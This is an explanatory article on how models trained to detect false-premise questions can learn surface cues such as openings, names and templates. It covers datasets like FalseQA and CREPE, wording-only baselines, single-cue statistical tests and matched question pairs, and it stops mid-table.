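# Surface cues and shortcut learning in models trained to detect false premises

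## What is a false-premise question, and what is a shortcut for spotting one?

A false-premise question takes something untrue for granted. For example, "How many eyes does the sun have?" assumes that the sun has eyes. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have often answered such questions as though nothing were wrong with them. Researchers can train a model to object instead, using examples written by people, programs or other models. But if the false-premise examples share an opening, a sentence pattern or a subject, the model can learn to object to that feature without checking what the question assumes, and researchers can easily miss this.

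### Premises and how questions carry them

A premise, which linguists call a presupposition, is something a question takes for granted. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) define premises using triples of subject, relation and object. "How many eyes does the sun have?" takes the triple (sun, has, eyes) for granted. That triple is false, so every question that builds on it has a false premise. "Does the sun have eyes?" uses nearly the same words but is not a false-premise question, because it asks whether the triple is true and can be answered completely with "no".

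Wording usually shows what a question takes for granted. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) lists the common triggers for these presuppositions, including question words ("Who did Jane talk to?" presupposes that Jane talked to someone), the word "the", possessives, and verbs such as "discover". The title question presupposes that some linguist invented the lightbulb, and in January 2021 Google answered it with Thomas Edison. But grammar does not show whether a presupposition is true, since "Which inventor patented the phonograph?" has the same form and its presupposition is true.

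Models sometimes accept a false premise even when they can state the correct fact. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, replied to Hu and colleagues that tiger eggs are larger than chicken eggs, but when they asked it directly, it replied that tigers do not lay eggs. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) used only facts that the model Llama-2-13b could state when asked, and its accuracy on false-premise questions about those facts was 24.3%. These are old models, and *MultiHoax* (2025) reports that newer ones easily handle simple cases like the colour of human wings, so the harder cases are now those with subtler premises.

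### The reply a false premise calls for

In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), the computer scientist S. Jerrold Kaplan argued that the right reply to a false-premise question corrects the premise. He was designing a program that answers typed questions from a database. Suppose a user asks which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners, and no department sells knives. "None" is correct, but it leaves the user believing that some departments sell knives. The cooperative answer is "No departments sell knives", which Kaplan called a corrective indirect response. In another of his examples, a user asks who failed a course, whether anyone failed it, and how many people passed it. The user gets an empty answer each time, then finds out that nobody taught the course that term.

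Kaplan distinguished two cases. In the first, every direct answer entails the proposition, as every answer to "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" entails that John takes lessons. In the second, looser case, all direct answers but one entail it. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" is an example, since "no" is true even if Sandy never sat them. The sun question also belongs here, because "zero" is a correct answer. Taken literally, though, the looser test also includes "Does the sun have eyes?", which is a reason to prefer the definition by triples.

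His program, CO-OP, used a question's sentence structure to identify what the user assumed. For "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?", the assumptions included that there are students, Fs and linguistics courses. If the query returned no results, CO-OP looked up each of these in the database, and could reply that it had found no linguistics courses. Any premise detector (a model or part of a model that decides whether a question has a false premise) needs some equivalent of that lookup.

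Some evidence suggests that people want the correction. Kim and colleagues showed five raters alternative replies to 100 questions with failed presuppositions. The raters preferred replies that named the failed presupposition to replies that only said the question was unanswerable. They also preferred these replies to ones padded with an irrelevant sentence from a related article, so length alone does not explain the preference.

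### Questions that fail for other reasons

Three other kinds of question also lack an ordinary answer.

When evidence is missing, the answer exists but the material at hand does not contain it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) pairs passages with questions that the passages cannot answer. One passage attributes the Black Death to a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis*, and the question is "Who discovered Y. pestis?" Somebody did discover it, so the premise is true. When the answer is unknown, as with "Is there a physics theory that can explain everything?", nobody has it and more context would not help. Impossible tasks, such as dividing a number by zero, break a formal rule.

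False-premise questions overlap with other kinds of unanswerable question. Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, lists "the last Fibonacci number" among impossible mathematical prompts, yet the phrase also presupposes that the sequence ends. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) treats every truly unanswerable type in Rajpurkar and colleagues' dataset as an "invalid premise". That works only if premises are judged against the passage. Judged against the world, the *Y. pestis* question has no false premise. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, argue for keeping the classes separate because they differ in what makes a label correct and in how one builds a matching answerable question. Labels can also be wrong. Their example of a false premise is "Why is CO₂ composed of oxygen?", but carbon dioxide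 does contain oxygen.

Some datasets mix false-premise questions with other kinds of unanswerable question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) pools 20 datasets to test whether models abstain when they should, though it sorts the questions into scenarios, including false premises. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses one label, "unknown", for questions about future events, unsolved problems, matters of opinion and more, and questions with false assumptions make up only 15.1% of that class. A model that does well on "unknown" questions may therefore do badly on false premises.

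The mixing also introduces a cue, since a model could separate the classes partly by style. Crowdworkers wrote Amayuelas and colleagues' unknown questions, while the known ones came from three existing question-answering datasets. Further training on this data made several models better at telling known from unknown questions, and the improvement carried over to SelfAware, a dataset introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). But SelfAware takes its unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and its answerable ones from the same three datasets, so a model that had learned to recognise those datasets would have improved there too. Both teams chose answerable questions close in meaning to the unanswerable ones, which reduces differences in topic more than in style.

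### How generated examples acquire regularities

Writing false-premise questions by hand is slow, so researchers automate it. Yuan and colleagues use three steps:

1. Take a true triple from Wikidata, a public database of facts: Albert Einstein was awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921.
2. Replace the object with a wrong one, here the prize of 1920.
3. Put the result into a template, a fixed sentence frame with slots, such as "Why was [person] awarded the [false prize]?"

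They used eight templates to produce 4,952 questions for their smaller model. They built the questions for evaluation, but the same method can produce training data. In *KG-FPQ*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) corrupt triples in the same way and then have GPT models write the sentences, which produced about 178,000 questions. Other pipelines start from examples instead of triples. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write new false-presupposition conversations after showing it a few existing ones, and kept 6,914 after removing duplicates and weak items.

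Questions built from the same template share its fixed words, so if the true-premise questions come from other templates or another source, a model can use those words to predict the label. Replacing the right object with a wrong one can also introduce cues, since a wrong object picked at random may fit the sentence oddly or be more obscure than the right one.

Having a language model write the sentences does not remove the problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, studied a related task in which a classifier sees two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Three language models wrote the second sentences. Classifiers that saw only those sentences, and so could not do the task as intended, still reached 86 to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the original human-written sentences. In the text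 from one model, Mistral, 99% of the sentences containing the capitalised word "There" belonged to the "follows" class. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict the first sentence. Some giveaway words came from the example in the prompt, so any pipeline that shows the generator a few samples to imitate could introduce shortcuts in the same way.

In earlier work, Rajpurkar and colleagues similarly found that the best system they tested scored at least 15.4 points lower on F1, a 100-point accuracy measure, when crowdworkers had written the unanswerable questions than when a program had generated them.

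### Shortcut learning

A surface cue is a feature of a question, such as its first word, length, names or topic, that a model can detect without checking the premise. A shortcut is a rule that relies on surface cues, works on the training data, and fails once the cues stop matching the labels. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions.

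"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" sorts decision rules by how widely they work. Many rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind. Shortcuts work on both and fail only on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works. In the paper's demonstration, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but was reduced to guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. Shape, size and position all fitted the training pictures equally well, so nothing in the data showed that shape was the intended cue.

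More data from the same source would not have helped. The usual practice of testing on a randomly held-out part of the data doesn't help either, because that part contains the same cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and had learned how common pneumonia was there.

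A toy training set for premise detection might contain 500 false-premise questions that all begin "Why did" and 500 true-premise questions that all begin "When did". Both openings presuppose that the event took place, so neither is evidence of whether it did. The rule "object if the first word is *Why*" still classifies every training question correctly, but it gets every question wrong if the openings are swapped at test time.

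| Data | Question | Premise | First-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Why did Napoleon invade Australia? | False | Objects (right) |
| Training | When did Napoleon invade Russia? | True | Accepts (right) |
| Swapped | When did Napoleon invade Australia? | False | Accepts (wrong) |
| Swapped | Why did Napoleon invade Russia? | True | Objects (wrong) |

The rule scores 100% on the training set and on any held-out questions from the same generator, but 0% on the swapped set. If the test openings are random, it scores 50%. In general, its accuracy equals the share of test questions that keep the training pairing. A detector that looked up Napoleon's campaigns would score 100% on all of these sets. Real models may fall in between. A model that checked the premise correctly in 60% of cases and relied on the opening in the rest would score 100% on the training set and 60% on the swapped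 set.

Four surface cues are the main suspects in generated false-premise data:

- **Template:** the model may recognise the sentence frame, much as Shaib (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, reports that models come to associate recurring sequences of parts of speech with particular subject areas.
- **Opening:** the first word or two may match the label, as in the toy set.
- **Name rarity:** invented or swapped-in names may be ones the model has seldom met, so that it objects to unfamiliarity.
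- **Topic:** false-premise examples may cluster in a few subjects, so that it objects to the subject.

### Recall, false alarms and AUC

Recall is the share of false-premise questions that a detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of true-premise questions that it wrongly flags. If a detector flags 90 of 100 false-premise questions and 30 of 100 true-premise ones, its recall is 90%, its false alarm rate is 30%, and its accuracy is 80%. Recall means little by itself, because a model that flags every question has a recall and a false alarm rate of 100%.

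Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so both rates depend on the threshold. AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require choosing one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false-premise question scores higher than a randomly chosen true-premise question, with ties counting half. Suppose three false-premise questions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three true-premise questions score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The false-premise question scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

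The AUC depends on which examples are paired. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of signals that a model's answer is correct, compares only attempts at the same problem, so a score that merely separates easy problems from hard ones gets no advantage. An AUC over a whole set of questions doesn't control for differences between questions in this way. The first-word rule gets a perfect 1 on the toy training set, but 0 once the openings are swapped.

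## How well can false premises be guessed from wording alone?

The first-word rule in the toy example does not use what a question assumes, so its score measures only how well the first word predicts whether the premise is false. Researchers can make a similar measurement on a real dataset with a wording-only baseline, a classifier limited to surface cues. If this baseline does much better than guessing, other models could also do well on that dataset without checking premises.

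The method comes from tasks whose input has several parts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes choosing which part to keep, reducing every training and test example to that part, training a new model on the reduced training set, and testing it on the reduced test set. Proebsting and Poliak did this with classifiers that saw only the second of two sentences. Reading through the data can't replace this method, because people judge examples one at a time and the patterns it detects show up only across the whole dataset.

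### Questions without their passages

In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, to predict from a question alone whether the document supplied with it contained an answer. They used three datasets. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, TyDi QA consists of questions by native speakers of 11 languages, and Rajpurkar and colleagues' SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote about a passage. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

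| Dataset | Always guessing one label | Question only | Question and document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.9 | 72.7 | 82.5 |
| TyDi QA | 58.2 | 70.2 | 79.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 94.1 |

Asai and Choi looked for cues in 50 Google queries that models had classified correctly both with and without the document. About a third were vague or not really questions. Others contained telltale phrases such as "which of the following", or asked for lists ("top 10 air defense systems in the world") that a single paragraph rarely supplies. Asai and Choi found the lower figure on SQuAD 2.0 somewhat surprising, and suggested that the crowdworkers had imitated answerable questions so well that the wording contained few clues that theirs were unanswerable.

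That explanation is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. Guessing is also less successful on SQuAD 2.0, because its two classes are the same size. The question-only model beat guessing by nearly the same margin on all three datasets (13.8 points on Natural Questions, 12.0 on TyDi QA and 13.0 on SQuAD 2.0). SQuAD 2.0 differs more in how much the document helps. Models that read the document scored 31 points higher than the question-only model there, compared with about 10 points higher on the other two datasets.

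These results concern missing evidence, so they provide little information about false premises. Kim and colleagues estimated that unverifiable presuppositions account for only about 21% of the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions. Even for those questions, "unverifiable" means that the supplied Wikipedia page did not support the presupposition, which may still be true.

### CREPE, and why retrieved passages did not help

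*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset with more relevant labels. It contains 8,466 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators read the most upvoted comment under each question to decide whether the question had a false premise, and they found one in 26% of the questions. One example is "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" (it isn't stored).

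Because the classes are unequal in size, Yu and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right and the share of the class's members that it finds. On the test set, where 25% of the questions have false premises, a model that never flags a false premise has an F1 of 85.7 on true-premise questions and 0 on false-premise ones, so its macro-F1 is 42.9.

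| System | Macro-F1 on the test set |
|---|---|
| Never objects | 42.9 |
| Copies the label of the most similar training question | 54.1 |
| Reads the question only | 66.9 |
| Reads the question and retrieved Wikipedia passages | 66.3 |
| Reads the comment only | 68.6 |
| Reads the question and the comment | 75.6 |
| People searching the web | 70.9 |
| People given the comment | 85.1 |

The trained systems all used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Adding Wikipedia passages did not change the score, so the 66.3 is not evidence that the system compared premises with them.

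Yu and colleagues traced 86% of the missed false premises to retrieval. In 42% of the misses the retrieved passages were off topic, in 32% they covered the topic but not the false premise, and in 12% they related to the premise too indirectly. This explains why retrieval didn't help, but not how the model scored 66.9 from the question alone. Yu and colleagues attributed that score to a likely bias in the distribution of questions, meaning that false-premise questions tend to look different from other questions.

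Adding the comment raised the question-only score by 8.7 points, but some of this gain may not come from checking the premise. The labels were based on the comments, which also have surface cues of their own. In a sample of 50 false-premise questions, 68% of the comments contained wording that signalled disagreement, usually a negation, but sometimes a word such as "actually" or a sentence such as "You are mistaken". A model could learn to detect this disagreement without understanding the correction.

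Retrieval remains a weak point for newer models. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash presuppositions written out as statements and asked whether they were true. The statements came from Syn-QA², a set of paired questions built from Wikidata. With no passages, the model correctly judged 92.3% of the false statements and 74.0% of the true ones. Four retrieved passages raised the first figure to 95.0% but lowered the second to 67.7%. Web search improved both figures by only one to two points.

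### Keeping knowledge out of the baseline

On SQuAD 2.0, a question-only model lacks the passage that determines the label, so any gain over guessing must come from cues in the question. This reasoning doesn't apply to CREPE's main setting, which supplies no passage. A question-only model there has everything a knowledgeable person would need. RoBERTa was pretrained on a large amount of text and may have learned that power plants don't store current. Its score of 66.9 therefore reflects both cues and knowledge, in unknown proportions. The same experiment would be even harder to interpret with today's models, which have far more knowledge.

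Strong models can also sometimes infer a missing part of the input. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models the answer options of multiple-choice tests without the questions. The models beat the best constant guess in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and Llama 2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, a commonsense test with four options. To find out how, the researchers asked models to guess the question from the options and then answer it. In 42% of the 43 science items where Llama 2 had picked the right option and invented an answerable question, that question meant the same as the real one. Doing well on partial input can thus involve a fair amount of reasoning, and does not by itself prove that a model uses superficial cues.

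To isolate surface cues, a baseline must be built so that it cannot check the premise against facts. The table shows the input that four such baselines would receive for the question "Why did Napoleon invade Australia?"

| Baseline | What it sees |
|---|---|
| First word | "Why" |
| Length | 5 words |
| Bag of words | "Australia", "did", "invade", "Napoleon", "why", in no order |
| Masked names | "Why did [name] invade [name]?" |

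A bag-of-words classifier usually gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. It starts with no knowledge of what words mean, so all it can learn about "Australia" is how often the training questions containing that word have false premises. If most of them do, it will also flag "When did James Cook reach Australia?", whose premise is true. This baseline is meant to find surface cues, including topic cues like this one.

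Masking names further isolates the effect of wording. Questions about Napoleon's real invasion of Russia and his imaginary invasion of Australia become identical, so no classifier can tell which is false. If accuracy is still above chance, something else in the sentence must be revealing the label. Masking works less well when the error lies in ordinary words. "How many eyes does the sun have?" contains no names to mask, and a pretrained model could still use facts about the sun from its training. Such cases require a classifier without that knowledge, as well as restricted input. Classifiers that predict from a question whether a model will hallucinate need the same care, since they can also rely on the question's topic or style.

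### Ignorant baselines on false-premise questions

Few researchers have run wording-only baselines on false-premise data. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) made the most useful comparison by training a bag-of-words classifier on two datasets. It reached an AUC of 0.87 on a sample of only 300 questions from SelfAware, whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. On a balanced sample of 1,000 CREPE questions, it reached 0.59. Both classes in CREPE come from the same forum and period, so the classifier has fewer differences in genre and vocabulary to exploit.

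The 0.59 suggests that individual words reveal only a little about CREPE's labels, and that the question-only model's 66.9 may partly reflect knowledge. But the two scores are hard to compare. Wagner tested on half of the sample, which left at most 500 questions for training, while Yu and colleagues had 3,462. A bag of words also loses word order, and the 0.59 is an AUC while the 66.9 is a macro-F1. The 0.59 is still a useful baseline. When Wagner asked five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters directly whether a question's premise was sound, four scored between 0.64 and 0.67, not far above the bag-of-words model, and the fifth scored 0.43, which is below chance.

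Du and Hu tested whether length alone could identify questions with false premises in FalseQA, the dataset of Hu and colleagues. They first standardised quotation marks, spacing and final punctuation, any of which might have differed between questions with and without false premises. Using a question's length as its score, they got an AUC of 0.526 on 1,374 questions, half of them with false premises, so length is almost useless as a cue there. This result does not show whether a question's opening, vocabulary or topic is a useful cue. Similar audits exist for answers instead of questions. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) summarises one of the benchmark TruthfulQA.

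When questions are generated from templates, the score also depends on whether the same templates appear in training and test. If the test templates are new, only cues that several templates share will help. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, used separate templates for training and test with questions about hospital records, including some the database could not answer. A wording-only baseline is worth running on both kinds of split, because the difference between the scores shows how much it relies on cues specific to individual templates.

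### Testing a single cue

A baseline gives one number for a whole dataset. Testing words individually can show which ones predict the label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simple statistical test for this. It assumes that in a task requiring real understanding of language, no single word should predict the label by itself. If the two labels are equally common, half of the questions containing any given word should have false premises.

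This is a strict standard. In ordinary life, a question about perpetual-motion machines probably does have a false premise, and a practical system might reasonably use that. Gardner and colleagues make a similar point about the word "amazing", which usually accompanies praise in film reviews. But a model that relies on the word has learned how reviewers tend to write, which is what the test is meant to detect.

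They also model how a cue gets into the data. Suppose that "Why did" would naturally open equal numbers of true- and false-premise questions, but the writer, or the program, discards a fraction r of the true-premise ones. The share of false premises among the remaining "Why did" questions is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The share is one half when r = 0 and approaches 1 as r approaches 1. It does not depend on the number of questions, so more data from the same source does not help.

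The test compares the observed share with a half. If an opening occurs in n questions, and a share p of those have false premises, then

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n).

The denominator is the standard error, the typical distance between p and 0.5 if the opening had nothing to do with the label. Suppose an opening occurs in 200 questions, and 130 of them have false premises. Then p = 0.65, the standard error is √(0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.035, and z = 0.15 / 0.035 ≈ 4.2. Tossing a fair coin 200 times would give 130 or more heads less than once in 50,000 attempts, so chance is a poor explanation. In the model above, a share of 65% corresponds to discarding about 46% of the true-premise questions.

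The same 65% share gives z ≈ 1.3 if the opening occurs 20 times, which could easily be luck, but z ≈ 13.4 if it occurs 2,000 times.

When the classes are unequal, the formula's 0.5 becomes p₀, the overall share of the class in question, and its 0.25 becomes p₀(1 − p₀). In CREPE, p₀ for false premises is 0.26. If 80 of the 200 questions with a given opening have false premises, z = (0.40 − 0.26) / √(0.26 × 0.74 / 200) ≈ 4.5, which makes the opening a clear cue for false premises. The unadjusted formula gives −2.8, which would wrongly link the opening to true premises.

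When many words are tested, some will look suspicious by luck. To account for this, Gardner and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. They applied it to SNLI, a large human-written dataset for the sentence-pair task that Proebsting and Poliak studied. For its 28,000 distinct words and an overall error rate of 1%, z has to exceed about 5. An opening with z = 4.2 would not count in a search that wide, but it would in a test of only 100 openings, where the threshold is about 3.7. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, so 200 questions from a handful of templates are weaker evidence than 200 that people wrote separately.

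A high z means that a cue is almost certainly real, but the cue may still be weak. If the opening with the 65% share occurs in 200 of 2,000 questions, a rule that flags those questions as having false premises and guesses on the rest will be right 51.5% of the time. Models may still pick up such weak cues. In SNLI, the words most strongly tied to the "neither" label are "for" and "to". Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI and compared, for each label, the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher with the high-z words. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

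### When the baseline finds nothing

A baseline that does no better than chance rules out only the cues that were in its input and that it could learn. This is the main argument of Feng and colleagues, and a small example with false premises shows why it holds. The example has 1,000 questions, 250 in each cell of this table.

| | Mentions a year | Mentions no year |
|---|---|---|
| Opens "Why did" | False premise | True premise |
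| Opens "How did" | True premise | False premise |

Half of the "Why did" questions have false premises, and so do half of the questions that mention a year. The single-cue test gives z = 0 for both features, and a classifier that adds a weighted score for each feature gets an AUC of 0.5. But a model that uses the combination of the two features can label every question correctly without any information about history.

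Feng and colleagues built a similar case from SNLI by adding a code word to each sentence of a pair, so that only the combination of code words revealed the label. A model could label every pair correctly if it saw both sentences, but could do no better than chance if it saw only one.

They found a milder version in the real dataset. A model given only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding a single word, the last noun of the first sentence, raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the model now solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. The extra noun should not help, because nobody could tell from "camera" alone whether "The young boy is crying" contradicts the missing sentence. Yet the model got this example right, apparently because cameras in SNLI tend to appear with smiling children.

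A weak baseline can also give false reassurance. The wrong answers in SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, were chosen to fool a group of simple classifiers, but BERT then solved it easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that such filtering may make data just hard enough to defeat the baselines it uses, while leaving other patterns for better models to find. Tests of generated false-premise questions would therefore benefit from several baselines, including at least one that can combine cues.

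A baseline that beats chance shows that a cue exists, but not that a model trained on the same data uses it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where AI agents went wrong, makes this point. Testing whether the model uses the cue requires changing either the cue or the premise in its input while keeping the other fixed.

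## How do matched question pairs test for shortcuts?

A matched pair is a true-premise question and a false-premise question worded as similarly as possible, such as "Why did Napoleon invade Russia?" and "Why did Napoleon invade Australia?" The premise changes, but most surface cues, including the opening, length and sentence pattern, stay the same. A detector that relies only on those shared cues will therefore give both questions the same answer and get one wrong.

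### Building FalseQA

FalseQA, Hu and colleagues' dataset, contains 2,365 matched question pairs. People wrote them by hand because false-premise questions are rare in ordinary text. Hu and colleagues first wrote 29 examples and sorted false premises into eight types of error. "How long has the Sun been transparent?" assumes a property that the Sun lacks, "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" assumes an event that never happened, and "What is the 50th largest province in China?" assumes that China has at least 50 provinces.

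Twenty annotators then wrote questions of these types. Each received source words, with a short sentence about each, and could skip any word that gave them no ideas. To keep the questions varied, Hu and colleagues asked for at least 5% of each error type and at least 10% of each of six question forms, with none above 30%. The finished dataset comes close to these targets, though list errors make up only 4.6% of it and yes-or-no questions only 8.5%.

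Next, the annotators edited each false-premise question into a true-premise one with as few changes as possible. People who write many false-premise questions fall into habits of style, and a model could learn those habits instead of the task. Hu and colleagues expected the edited pairs to differ only in whether the premise was correct, which would leave few shortcuts to learn. They split the dataset by pairs, with 1,187 for training, 491 for validation and 687 for testing.

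Two pairs that they print show how unevenly the editing worked.

| False premise | True premise | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| List a software that is developed by Edison. | List a software that is developed by Bill Gates. | One name |
| What was the place where the tennis match was launched in the 1200s? | What was the place where the French Open was held in 2021? | The event, the verb and the date |

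The Edison pair does, or nearly does, what Hu and colleagues wanted, but the two tennis questions share little more than a sentence frame. A model could judge them correctly without knowing when people first played tennis, by rejecting questions with medieval dates or by accepting any question that names a famous tournament.

The questions stayed about the same length, at least, with false-premise ones averaging 10.6 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and true-premise ones 10.4. This fits the near-chance AUC that Du and Hu got from length alone.

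### What a pair guarantees

If a detector's verdict depends only on what the two questions in a pair share, it either flags both or accepts both, and exactly one verdict is right. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, but its pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which it judges both questions correctly, is zero.

Matching questions in pairs controls for every feature the two questions share, including combinations that nobody thought to check. Simple baselines missed the shortcut in the earlier example, where "Why did" together with a year gave away the label. If each of those questions had a partner with the same opening and year but the opposite label, the combination would not predict the label either.

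Random guessing does slightly better on pairs than a fixed rule. If a detector flags every question with probability p, it is right about the false-premise member with probability p and about the true-premise member with probability 1 − p. It gets both right with probability

p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)².

The squared term is never negative, so the result is at most 1/4, reached when p is one half. A detector that flags 90% of questions at random gets only 9% of pairs right. The limit still holds if p depends on something both questions in a pair share, such as their opening words. A detector that flags 80% of "Why did" questions and 20% of "When did" questions gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of pairs right for both kinds.

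Ordinary accuracy does not determine pair accuracy. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Let R be the share of pairs with both answers right, D the share with both wrong, and U the share with exactly one right. Then

accuracy = R + U/2.

One detector might get both questions right in half of the pairs and one question right in the other half. Another might get both right in three quarters of the pairs and both wrong in the rest. Both have an accuracy of 75%, but their pair accuracies are 50% and 75%.

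Recall and the false alarm rate only limit pair accuracy to a range. Pair accuracy is at least recall minus the false alarm rate, and at most the smaller of recall and one minus the false alarm rate. Hu and colleagues scored questions individually, so their figures show only that pair accuracy was between 73.2% and 86.0% for the best model they trained purely to classify.

Separating pairs with one wrong verdict (U) from pairs with two (D) also helps diagnose the errors. In a pair with opposite labels, a detector that gets exactly one question right has given both the same verdict, so U measures how often the edit failed to change the verdict. If both verdicts are wrong, the edit changed the verdict in the wrong direction, as might happen if the true-premise question contained the more unusual name.

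Researchers in neighbouring fields use the same all-or-nothing score. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, took examples from ten existing test sets and made small edits that usually changed the right answer. They counted a group of edited examples as passed only if the model got every one right. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of how models judge diagnostic evidence, scores its 49 pairs the same way. Scores from so few pairs are rough, since the margin of error with 50 items can reach 14 points in either direction.

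The 25% limit assumes that the detector classifies each question separately. If it is given both questions and must pick the one with the false premise, guessing succeeds half the time. The same is true if the test only checks which question in the pair gets the higher score. A detector that scores the false-premise question 0.9 and the true-premise one 0.8 has ranked them correctly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would still flag both.

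### What the changed words can give away

Each word that both questions in a pair share occurs once with each label, so the pair doesn't make that word more useful as a cue. The words that differ are not balanced in this way. If annotators often use Edison as the wrong person in a false premise, "Edison" will occur mostly in false-premise questions. A model can then learn to flag any question that names him, including "When did Edison patent the phonograph?", which has a true premise. This rule could still do very well on test pairs from the same annotators, even when measured by pair accuracy.

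The changed words can also differ systematically in other ways. Randomly chosen names tend to be more obscure, and writers may choose extreme dates, as in the tennis pair. Even careful instructions can allow such differences. *RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests for recommendations, requires each pair to keep the scenario and most of the wording, and to introduce exactly one error with the smallest possible phrase. But writers can add a phrase instead of changing one, so the faulty requests could end up longer.

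In some tasks, the changed part does determine the correct answer. Du and Hu built 800 pairs of mathematical prompts in which both members use the same operation but only one has an answer. Dividing 84 by zero is impossible because of the zero, so a model that rejects a zero divisor has learned the correct rule. By contrast, whether the name "Edison" makes a premise false depends on the rest of the question.

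"Edison" should therefore occur equally often in both classes by the standard that Gardner and colleagues set in "Competency Problems", and so should every other changed word of this kind.

It also matters whether the model trains on pairs of the same kind. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues keep their edited examples out of training, because a model that saw them could learn new simple rules from the edits. FalseQA's training and test sets both contain pairs from the same pool of annotators, so any habits in the annotators' editing could help a model on the test.

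### A crossed set of four

The remedy is to use every changed word in both true-premise and false-premise questions. For example, Jane Austen published *Emma* and Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein*. Putting all four combinations of author and title into the question "When did X publish Y?" gives each author and each title one true-premise and one false-premise question. A rule based on only the author or only the title then gets exactly half of the questions right.

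A rule that adds up evidence from both names also fails. Suppose a detector gives every word a weight, adds the weights, and flags the question if the total exceeds a threshold. The words "When did" and "publish" add the same amount to all four questions, so only the names can make the totals differ. For example, Austen could have weight 1, Shelley 3, *Emma* 2 and *Frankenstein* 5.

| Question | Premise | Score |
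|---|---|---|
| When did Jane Austen publish *Emma*? | True | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| When did Mary Shelley publish *Frankenstein*? | True | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| When did Jane Austen publish *Frankenstein*? | False | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| When did Mary Shelley publish *Emma*? | False | 3 + 2 = 5 |

The two true-premise scores add up to 11, and so do the two false-premise scores. The two sums are equal for any weights because they contain the same four numbers. To get all four questions right, the detector would need both false-premise scores above the threshold and neither true-premise score above it. This is impossible, because the false-premise sum would then be larger than the true-premise sum.

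An additive detector can still get three of the four questions right. With a threshold of 4, the detector in the table wrongly flags only the question about Shelley and *Frankenstein*. A score somewhat above 50% on crossed questions therefore doesn't prove that a model checks premises. The AUC within a set is a stricter test, because an additive detector always gets 0.5. Its scores for the two false-premise questions have the same sum as its scores for the two true-premise questions, so one class's scores always lie between the other's. The false-premise question therefore scores higher in exactly two of the four comparisons, counting ties as half.

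The next table shows the best scores that various rules can achieve on such sets. Pair accuracy uses pairs of questions by the same author.

| Rule | Accuracy | Pair accuracy | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always objects | 50% | 0% | 0% |
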